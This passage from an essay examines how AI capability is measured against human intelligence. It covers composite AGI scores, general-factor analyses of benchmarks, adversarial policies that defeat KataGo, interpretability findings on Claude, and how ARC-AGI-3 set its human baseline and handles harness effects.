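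Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts. One criticism is that, if this comparison is right, adding up the scores is the wrong calculation. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average lets strengths compensate for gaps, and proposes a measure that penalizes imbalance. GPT-5 gets about 24 percent on that measure. It would get zero on a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, because one of its scores is zero. The average and both of these alternatives use the same ten results. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the total can mislead. They say a system with 90 percent overall and no long-term memory would in effect have amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores. They also say other weights could be reasonable.

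People also disagree about what counts as part of the system. GPT-5 gets zero for storing memories because the test doesn't let it use external tools such as a searchable database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such tools "capability contortions", meaning that they use one strength to hide a weakness. A LessWrong post, *A bad definition of AGI*, asks why reasoning step by step in writing, which GPT-5 was allowed to do, isn't also a contortion, since it uses a model's skill with text to make up for weak logic. The post seems right that the paper needs a clearer rule. But a person with a notebook still has a memory of their own, and Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, thinks some of the gaps in current systems are in raw skills and that better software around the model won't be enough.

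Calibration also remains a problem. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that evidence from people can't show whether the adapted questions measure the same property in machines. The speed component, for example, includes reaction times and drawing circles with a mouse, because people who are quick at simple tasks also tend to do somewhat better on other mental tests. But a company could make a model react faster by running it on better chips, without changing its answers.

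### The case against a single scale

Hendrycks and colleagues score intelligence as a percentage, treating it as something that a system can have more or less of, like height. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this the linear model of intelligence, the view that all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. On this model, AI starts below human intelligence, reaches it and then exceeds it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel raise three objections to using human intelligence as a benchmark on that scale.

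The standard is *shifting*, because people revise it whenever a machine meets it. Chess seemed a high point of human intellect until computers mastered it, and then it seemed to require little intelligence. This is the weakest of the three objections, since people may have learned something. They had assumed that only a generally intelligent being could play chess well, and Deep Blue showed that this was false.

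The standard is also *vague*, because nobody knows how to weigh one set of strengths and weaknesses against another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores of 145 and 81 are an example, as are the three totals for GPT-5.

Finally, the human standard is "arguably unprincipled". Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why apes aren't the standard, since they presumably have general intelligence even though they can't spell. People learn to speak without much effort and find abstract logic hard, so speech will count as basic and logic as advanced on a test built around people. How serious this objection is depends on why someone is making the comparison. An employer who wants to know whether a machine can replace an accountant has a good reason to compare it with accountants. The objection is much stronger against someone who simply wants to know how intelligent the machine is.

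Chilson and Schwitzgebel also doubt that general intelligence is a single thing. Seeing the objects in a cluttered room and solving a word puzzle both take very complex processing, but it isn't obvious that they belong to one ability. If they don't, a score that combines them depends on how we chose to combine them, and we could have chosen differently. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer to define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in a range of environments, which gives it a huge number of dimensions and no correct way to combine them.

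On this view, a ridiculous mistake doesn't show that a model is unintelligent, any more than a high IQ score shows that it has a person's other abilities. Image classifiers sometimes make absurd errors when someone alters a picture in ways that people can't see. But people fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes this as proof that people lack general intelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that if intelligence itself matters morally, an AI system could have moral standing even though its intelligence is very unlike ours. If intelligence matters only because it tends to accompany something else, such as sentience (the capacity to feel), machines might have one without the other.

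### What one number can predict

The best reply to these objections is that a single scale can work well even if intelligence has many dimensions, as long as those dimensions are correlated. Chilson and Schwitzgebel more or less allow for this, since they say a single scale loses a huge amount of information to the extent that the correlations are weak. Among language models, the correlations between dimensions have been strong.

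Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, treated AI models as if they were people taking a set of mental tests. He collected the scores of 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, although more than half of the possible scores were missing. For 19 models, he had complete results on five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school maths, competition maths, programming and graduate-level science. He then calculated the first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. It captured 90 percent of the variation, compared with the 40 to 60 percent he gives as typical for people. He also cites a larger study by Ilić and Gignac, in which a general factor accounted for about 66 percent of the variation among 591 models.

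Some of this general factor reflects progress over time. Giving the same tests to five-year-olds and adults would also produce a very strong general factor, most of it due to age. Krakauer therefore subtracted the part of each score that a model's release date predicts. The first component still captured 77 percent of the remaining variance, so a model that is unusually good at one test for its time tends to be unusually good at the others.

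Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, built the public Epoch Capabilities Index on the same idea. Epoch gives each model one number for capability and each benchmark one for difficulty, choosing the numbers that best fit the known scores. The index can therefore compare two models that have never taken the same test. It assumes that one dimension is enough to describe capability, so the evidence for that has to come from how well the index predicts actual scores.

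Strong correlations also make the choice of weights less important. Suppose that two evaluators use the same two tests, and that scores on both tests have the same spread. One evaluator gives the tests weights of 80 and 20 percent, and the other gives them 20 and 80. If the scores on the two tests have a correlation of $r$, the evaluators' totals have a correlation of

$$\rho = \frac{0.32 + 0.68\,r}{0.68 + 0.32\,r}$$

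If the tests are unrelated, $\rho$ is only 0.47, and the evaluators will often disagree about which of two models is better. With the average correlation of 0.82 that Krakauer found across eight benchmarks, $\rho$ is 0.93, and the evaluators will agree nearly every time unless the models are close. So a change of weights can reverse a ranking, as it did with universal intelligence, but it can't easily do so when models that are better at one ability tend to be better at the others. In Hendrycks and colleagues' scores, an extreme case, GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead.

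That is a strong reply, and it explains why people who work with these models find it natural to say that one is simply better than another. However, the correlations may be getting weaker. Among models released from September 2024, when developers began to train models specially for long reasoning, Krakauer found an average correlation of 0.43 between four benchmarks, and the first component captured only 64 percent of the variance. With $r$ at 0.43, the two evaluators' totals have a correlation of about 0.75. But only four models had complete results, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm a change. The best models had also come close to the maximum score on some of the benchmarks, which left little variation in their scores to correlate.

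Krakauer sees more evidence of specialization in what remains after he removes the general factor. Seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks become negative, and the average is −0.24. Most of this negative correlation probably follows from the arithmetic of removing the factor. The five benchmarks count almost equally towards it, so removing it leaves each model with scores that add up to about zero. A model that is above expectation on one benchmark must then be below it on others, and this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The positive correlations that remain between competition maths and graduate science, and between school maths and programming, are more informative.

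It's also unclear what the general factor among models is. Sühr and colleagues suggest that it might only reflect how much computing power developers used for training. If so, it would predict scores just as well, but "intelligence" would be a questionable name for it. Developers can also deliberately break the correlations between test scores. MMLU, a widely used knowledge benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a company could raise its model's average score by training it on law, but this wouldn't make the model more intelligent in general.

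All these correlations are across models, with no people in the sample, and people have a different profile of scores. This is the most important limit on using the correlations to judge whether a machine is human-level. In the following example, the three models' scores on two tests rise together, but the person's scores don't fit the pattern.

| | Written puzzles | Picture puzzles | Total, weights 80/20 | Total, weights 20/80 |
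|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 30 | 20 | 28 | 22 |
| Model Q | 60 | 50 | 58 | 52 |
| Model R | 90 | 80 | 88 | 82 |
| Person | 60 | 95 | 67 | 88 |

Both sets of weights put the models in the same order, with R first and P last. But the person scores well below model R with the first set and above it with the second. A single score can therefore be useful for comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4 but not for comparing either with a person. The weights stop mattering only when a machine is at least as good as the person at everything on the list, or no better at anything.

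### LeCun and Hassabis on whether people are general

The argument about scales raises the question of whether human intelligence is general at all. Yann LeCun said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder reported that he thinks the term refers to human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialized and only seems general to us. In an earlier talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called "AGI" a misnomer for the same reason. He later co-wrote a paper that proposes "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as a better goal, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept*. The paper argues that evolution specialized us and that we can't see our own blind spots.

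Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". He argued that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Any finite mind has to specialize to some extent, but in his view the brain is still general because it could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

The two claims are compatible, since LeCun is talking about what people are good at and Hassabis about what they could learn. For example, nobody can calculate a hundred digits of pi in their head, but the mathematician John Machin worked them out by hand in 1706. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January 2026 that both men said the language models of the time were not a path to human-level intelligence.

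If LeCun is right, the ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition are those of one specialized species, and a score of 100 percent would show that a machine covers our specialities. Hassabis's kind of generality would need a different test, because a system's present knowledge and skills don't show what it could learn with more time. In the 2019 paper that introduced the ARC-AGI puzzles, Chollet argued that tests of general ability in AI should ignore accumulated knowledge and measure how well a system acquires new skills. Of the ten abilities, long-term memory storage is probably the closest to skill acquisition, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on it.

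## Go programs and a language model's arithmetic

A test score shows how often a system gets the right answer but not how it does so. Two systems with equal scores may use different methods, so one can fail on problems that the other solves easily. Researchers have studied both methods and results in Go programs and in a language model's arithmetic.

### From beginner to champion

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, mainly by searching through huge numbers of possible moves. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. Go was much harder to master by search because it has far more possible moves than chess and no simple rule for judging who is ahead. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions, so it only had to search the promising continuations. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol,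 one of the best players in the world.

Programs usually took decades to get from beginner to champion. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives about 49 years for chess. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) each give more than 30 years. AI Impacts has made similar estimates for the computer game StarCraft and for classifying photographs.

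| Task | Starting level | Final level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Superhuman | About 49 |
| Draughts | Beginner | Superhuman | About 38 |
| Go | Beginner | Superhuman | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | About 20 |
| Image classification | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 |

Some of the dates are debatable. The period given for draughts ends in 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before he withdrew because of cancer. AI Impacts concludes only that Chinook was nearly as good as the best player.

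One reason for these long periods is that human players differ enormously. Chess players have Elo ratings, which run from about 800 for a beginner to a record of 2882. The ratings predict player A's average score against player B, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Here $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings. The formula gives the beginner an expected score of about six points in a million games against the record holder. Chess programs were between these two players in strength for roughly half a century, and people could have called them human-level at any time during that period.

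The number of years is only a rough measure of the human range, because it also depends on how many people worked on a problem and how quickly computers improved. Image classification is a counterexample, although the step from an untrained to a trained person is probably smaller than the step from a beginner to a champion. The games show that the human range can be wide for a machine, but not that it is wide for every skill.

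### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by playing against itself. Its neural network gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win, and the program uses both to search ahead. When it searches 4,096 positions per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program, called an adversary, to beat KataGo. The adversary played against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. It had no access to KataGo's weights, the numbers that determine how the network responds, but it could run the network on any position to predict KataGo's reply. It trained first against early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

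The first adversary exploited the fact that a game of Go ends when both players pass. KataGo, playing without search, passed while it was still behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. The adversary won 99.9 percent of these games. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the corrected version.

So they trained a second adversary against the corrected version, and this one won by capturing stones. A player captures a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't defend the ring until it is too late, and losing so many stones at once decides the game. The strategy also works without the added rule.

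| Positions KataGo searches per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Searching more positions helps KataGo, but searching ten million takes over an hour per move even on a powerful home computer. Training the adversary took about 14 percent as much computing power as training KataGo.

People can use the strategy too. One of the paper's authors, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would be enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Other people have since beaten several other strong Go programs in the same way.

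The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs, so the players can't all be ranked on one scale. By the Elo formula, the adversary's 97.3 percent win rate would place it more than 600 points above KataGo. The amateurs who beat the adversary would have to rank higher still, but KataGo easily beats amateurs. Ratings normally work well because such circles are rare among people who are trying to play good Go. But even in Go, which has clear winners and losers, which player is better can depend on the opponent.

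### What the network gets wrong about a ring

In games it loses to the adversary, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 percent for most of the game. Often the estimate collapses only one move before it loses the ring. KataGo fails to detect the danger, rather than deliberately sacrificing the stones for an advantage elsewhere.

To find out where the mistake arises, Wang and colleagues compared the network's activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring of stones and one with a broken ring. Activity was fairly similar up to the network's 25th layer, but in the 26th a few channels, or groups of units, differed strongly. Training KataGo on rings changed the same channels in a similar way. This links those channels to the weakness but doesn't explain what they compute.

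A person who understands capture can follow a group around the board and count the empty points next to it, whatever its shape. KataGo's network seems to judge a group's safety differently, in a way that works on nearly all the shapes that come up when it plays against itself but fails on rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, conclude that the best Go programs fail to represent ring shapes, which human amateurs learn easily.

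Their evidence comes from three attempts to remove the weakness:

- **Practice with rings.** From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08 percent, from positions with rings. The original adversary stopped winning, but further training against the improved program produced new ones. One of these beat a KataGo network from May 2024 in 56 percent of games, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.
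- **Repeated attack and defence.** Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against an adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and did this nine times. The final KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries. But a new one, trained with less than 5 percent as much computing power, won 81 percent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move.
- **A different network.** KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas. Tseng and colleagues suspected that this design made rings difficult, so they trained a Go program with a transformer instead. It reached professional level but lost to the same kind of attack.

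The third result suggests that the weakness comes from self-play rather than from one type of network. A program that only plays copies of itself may never meet an opponent who makes it defend a ring, so it can judge rings badly without losing games for it. This is still a hypothesis. Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness that doesn't involve rings, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from taking one back.

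The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the tests don't show whether Go programs from 2025 and 2026 have the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues thought a robust program might be possible but would probably need significant design changes.

### What the losses don't show

KataGo is still far stronger than any professional in normal play. It had been public since 2019, and many professionals had used it for practice and analysis, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them. The losses show that its worst play is very bad, but its average play can still be superhuman. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's term "strange intelligence" fits this combination well.

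The comparison with people is also a little unfair, because nobody can play thousands of games against a human champion who never adapts, keeping whatever works. Doing so might reveal embarrassing weaknesses in the champion too, so KataGo's losses alone don't prove that machines have worse blind spots than people.

Attempts to defend against the attack are better evidence of a difference in kind. A novice can learn to defend against it after someone explains it, and the variants are no harder for people. KataGo trained on a great many rings and still lost to rings with a slightly different shape or a different group inside, so it doesn't seem to have learned the general rule that people use.

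### Two routes to 95

A language model can add 36 and 59 as reliably as a person with pencil and paper. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, does it. They built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to something recognizable, such as a number ending in 6. They then traced how the features affected one another and tested the results by suppressing or replacing features in the original model.

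For 36 + 59, they found two calculations that run in parallel:

1. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
2. The other works out the last digit exactly. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5.
3. The model combines the two results. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

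When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. They traced the sum in this longer conversation too and found the same features as before. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe addition from text written by people, but learned to add through whatever changes in training improved its predictions.

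People also misreport how they think, so it would be easy to read too much into the false description. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) compare it with experiments on "choice blindness", in which people choose between two photographs, the experimenter secretly swaps them, and many people then explain why they preferred the one they had rejected. Dehaene and Naccache think people can report accurately on slow, step-by-step thinking but often invent explanations for the rest of their thinking.

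The two parallel routes are a more interesting difference, but Lindsey and colleagues compared them with the standard written method, not with measurements of people doing sums. Many people know by heart that 6 and 9 make 15, as the model in effect does, and some of them probably also estimate the size of an answer. The model doesn't use the written method here, but some part of a human brain may do something similar to what the model does.

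The last-digit feature is also more general than a memorized answer, because the model reuses it in different contexts. The lookup table in Ned Block's objection to Turing would have no such part to reuse. The feature is active when the model reads a table of astronomical observations in which one period starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes, and so should end at minute 45. It is also active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to work out the year from when the journal began. Replacing the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

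The researchers selected these examples from their successes. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

### A structure that resembles the human one

There is also evidence that language models and people organize some of their thinking in similar ways. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses many of the same features to find the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and determines the language of the answer separately. It shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, particularly between languages with different alphabets.

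A larger similarity comes from global workspace theory, an influential account of how people become aware of information. According to the theory, the brain has many specialized processes that work without our noticing, such as those that control posture. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared "workspace", where many of these processes can use it. We can then talk about it and reason with it.

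Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. They started with the concepts that a model could put into words if someone asked. To find them, they calculated how a small change in the model's activity at one layer tends to affect what it writes later:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

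- $h_{\ell,t}$ is the model's activity at layer $\ell$ while it processes the word at position $t$.
- $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is its activity at the last layer, at the same position or a later one, which determines the next word.
- The fraction measures how much a small change in the first changes the second.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over positions and a thousand texts. Averaging picks out concepts that the model can generally put into words, and not ones that happen to affect its output in a single context.

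The resulting "J-space" accounts for less than 10 percent of the variation in the model's activity, but it matters a great deal for reasoning. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appears in the J-space although the word is nowhere in the text. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such replacements produced the answer that fit the new word 70 percent of the time.

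Other tasks don't depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said that the language was French and that the country's old currency was the franc, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. This resembles the difference between deliberate and automatic behavior in people.

When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of its J-space in that order as the calculation moved through the layers, matching the steps a person would go through. But replacing small numbers in the J-space often failed to change the model's answers, which may mean that it handles them elsewhere. Perhaps the model adds two numbers automatically, by routes it can't report, and uses the J-space to pass the result to the next step. Gurnee and colleagues offer another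 explanation, which is that their method doesn't capture the model's representation of small numbers well.

They also tested for "ignition", which in the theory happens when one interpretation of unclear information suddenly takes over the human workspace. They fed the model blends of two country names in varying proportions. In the early layers, its activity followed these proportions fairly smoothly. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it settled on one country or the other.

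Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces Dehaene and Naccache as invited commentators. The two neuroscientists, who helped develop global workspace theory, suggest that brains and machines may converge on a workspace because it is a good solution to a problem they share. Their suggestion is plausible because nobody designed a workspace into Claude, and it was there before the training that turned the model into an assistant. However, the two have an obvious interest in their own theory.

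Claude also learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so it isn't a fully independent case. The experiments compare its activity with a theory about the brain, not with brain recordings. Dehaene and Naccache mention recordings from monkeys that suggest brains may store concepts in overlapping patterns, as language models do, but they leave this as a question for future research. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on a different, openly available model.

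### How far the mechanisms differ

Whether two mechanisms are different in kind depends on how closely we compare them. KataGo and a professional both pick out promising moves and look ahead, but they differ in how they judge whether a group of stones is safe. Claude and a person can both work through a long calculation one step at a time, but do the individual additions differently. At the level of chips and neurons, the machines have almost nothing in common with us.

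When we judge machines by human standards, a difference in method matters only if it changes how the machine does on new problems. KataGo's method of judging groups clearly matters, because it fails where a novice would succeed. Nobody has shown that Claude's method of adding leads to unusual mistakes, so it gives us much less reason to distrust a high score in arithmetic.

Language models also have a different kind of memory from people. Human working memory fades within seconds, while Claude can retrieve its earlier internal activity from anywhere in the text it is processing. But a person can keep thinking about something for as long as they like, whereas Claude goes through a fixed number of layers for each word and has to write something to continue. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed much of the J-space, the model did far better on school maths problems if it could write out its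 steps than if it had to answer at once.

These differences limit what we can infer about machines from people's failures. Someone who can't repeat a page word for word after one reading is limited by human memory, so their failure is very weak evidence about a language model that still has the page in its context.

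## Benchmarks scaled to human performance

The best argument for measuring machines against people is that a raw score means little on its own. If a program solves 40 percent of a set of puzzles, the simplest way to find out whether that is impressive is to give the same puzzles to people. People are also the only clear example we have of general intelligence, so a task that people learn quickly and machines can't learn at all shows that the machines lack something a mind can have.

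The ARC-AGI puzzles and METR's time horizons are probably the best-known benchmarks scaled to human performance. ARC-AGI tests whether a machine can learn something new as efficiently as people do. METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person.

### Games without instructions

Each of Chollet's original ARC-AGI puzzles from 2019 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One hidden rule turns the left grid of each pair into the right one, and the test-taker has to apply that rule to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle. The two people who set the human baseline scored 97 and 98 percent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The program that won the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20 percent of the puzzles.

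AI systems later became good at these puzzles, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, suspects that this is partly because developers trained them on similar ones. In support, the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given a puzzle as a grid of numbers, called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning. ARC-AGI uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt didn't mention the colours or name the benchmark.

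ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In a public game called ls20, the player moves through a maze, and stepping on a switch changes an icon elsewhere on the screen. The designers made the games rely only on basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and that things fall, and left out letters, numbers and conventions like green for "go". Each game starts with an easy level, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

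The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It measures efficiency by counting actions in the game, so a player can think for as long as they like between moves without losing points.

### How ARC Prize set the human baseline

About ten members of the public tried each game at a testing centre in San Francisco. They had one attempt and a recommended limit of 20 minutes. The foundation considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. For each level, it then took the median number of actions among the people who had completed it. A machine's score for a level is

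$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where $h$ is the human median and $a$ is the number of actions the machine took. If the median is 10 actions, a machine that takes 10 scores 100 percent, one that takes 20 scores 25 percent, and one that takes 100 would score 1 percent. In practice, the foundation stops a machine after about five times the human median, so a completed level earns roughly 4 percent or more. A machine that beats the human median can score up to 115 percent on a level, which can make up for a slightly weak level elsewhere, but no game counts for more than 100 percent. Later levels have more weight.

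ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* states that humans can solve 100 percent of the games. This is true of the players as a group, but not of a typical player. In its records for the 25 public games, players finished the game in only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. All ten players finished one game, but only two of twelve finished another. Even if every player had only a 42 percent chance of finishing any game, a group of ten would have at least two finishers in about 96 percent of games.

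A forum user, momom2, calls the contrast between 100 percent for humans and under 1 percent for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation chose its measure to get the result it wanted. This seems too harsh, since the foundation openly looked for games that people can solve, and it published the rules and the public records. But momom2 is right that "humans" can score 100 percent without any one person doing so. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI used the same records to estimate that the average tester scored 48 percent on the public games. OpenAI benefits from a low human score, but its estimate is plausible given that 58 percent of attempts end before the last level.

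The median also leaves out everyone who got stuck. If only two people reached and completed a hard final level, the "median human" is one of the two best players in the group. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player as its baseline, which was even stricter. It switched to the median after finding a level where one lucky choice at the start could decide who got the lowest count.

### From 0.5 to 99.9 percent

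When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best AI score was 0.50 percent, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9 percent with its Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a task. Both scores were on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize keeps back for testing commercial models.

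The model was the same in both cases, but it retained different information between moves. With the Standard harness, Astra could keep only the notes it wrote for itself. With the Provider Adapter, it also kept its hidden reasoning, and the software condensed the conversation when it became too long.

| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
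| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Astra did far better with reasoning turned off and the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning and the Standard harness. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

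The Provider Adapter is the fairer choice for comparing models with people, at least in terms of memory, because a person playing one of these games doesn't forget their reasoning after every move. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that harness. That may be a reasonable requirement for an AGI, but the human testers didn't have to meet it. They also had no scratch pad, so neither harness reproduces their situation exactly.

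The foundation originally kept harnesses off its official leaderboard because programmers can put their own intelligence into them. In one example from the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, a harness built by Duke University researchers raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. This objection is much weaker against the Provider Adapter, because the features it turns on are ones that OpenAI already uses in its ordinary products, and they contain no advice about how to play.

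Comparisons between models have to use the same test setup. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9 percent for Astra against 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, used a different harness for each model. With the Standard harness for both, Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still an enormous improvement in less than two months.

Astra's efficiency is harder to dismiss, because with the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning it took fewer actions than the human median on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to need much more trial and error than people, even when they won. Astra may also have beaten the average tester with the Standard harness. It scored 62.7 percent on the semi-private games, which are harder for people than the public ones. If the average tester scores about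 48 percent on the public games, they would probably score lower on the semi-private ones.

### The same game on different terms

Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more if they finished it. Testers finished 42 percent of their attempts, so each finished game cost about $35, roughly a tenth of Astra's cost per game. By Grace's distinction, Astra has reached human level at these games but not at human cost. The gap is much larger if we count only the electricity a tester's brain uses, which ARC Prize estimates at less than a tenth of a cent per game.

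The format of the games also differed between people and models. People saw a coloured picture, while the models received a grid of text, though ARC Prize says both received identical information. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, tested how much this matters by giving Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20 in several forms. The model used 200 to 300 actions with the grid as raw numbers and never reached the goal. It needed 12 to 24 actions with a picture, and 6 when it could also write and run code, compared with about 10 for a person.

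Banwait concludes that the main difficulty is seeing the game, not planning what to do. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reaches the opposite conclusion about perception, because models with the right harness had solved some games from the same text. Banwait's experiment was a single trial on one easy level, so it can't settle the disagreement. But it suggests that a model can fail a game for reasons that have little to do with learning efficiency, much as a person might if playing from a printout of 4,096 numbers.

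Banwait also built a system around a smaller, openly available model and entered it in the ARC Prize competition, which requires the whole test to run on one graphics processor within nine hours and without internet access. It scored 16.53 on the hidden games, compared with 1.21 for the winner of the competition's first milestone. So in late 2026, a commercial model with a large budget could beat most people at these games, but the best result Banwait reports under the competition's limits was far below the human baseline.

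Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, predicting that people will look back on roughly this time, and perhaps this model, as the arrival of AGI. ARC Prize calls Astra a major milestone but doesn't claim that it is AGI, since the games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, unlike most of what people do. That is a fair point, but it was equally true in March, when the low scores looked like evidence that AGI was far away.

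### When people disagree with the answer key

ARC-AGI-3 at least has clear winners, but many other benchmarks test things like humour or moral judgement, and count an answer as correct if it matches a label someone gave the question. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) checked such labels against people's answers. They took 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks and had 117 people rate each possible answer from 0 to 100.

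On average, people agreed with the official label 69.7 percent of the time. Agreement ranged from 88 percent on simple ethical questions to 45 percent, worse than guessing, on whether a remark is supportive. One of these remarks was "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." The benchmark labels it unsupportive, but people rated its supportiveness 69 out of 100 on average.

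A model that matched every label on these benchmarks would only be better than people at predicting what the person who wrote the labels thought, though its score would make it seem far above human level. Ying and colleagues chose benchmarks on subjective matters, where they expected this problem, so 69.7 percent isn't an estimate for benchmarks in general. Some benchmarks ask questions that can be settled without a survey, such as whether a proof is valid.

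They recommend ways to test for "human-like" performance, meaning answers similar to people's, with similar mistakes and doubts. They want developers to collect answers from a large sample of people, keep the whole spread of answers rather than just the most common one, and record how sure each person is. When a photograph of a dress went viral, nearly everyone was certain of its colours, but people disagreed about what the colours were. An average would wrongly suggest that each person was unsure. They also ask for tasks that rest on a theory of the ability being tested and resemble situations people face.

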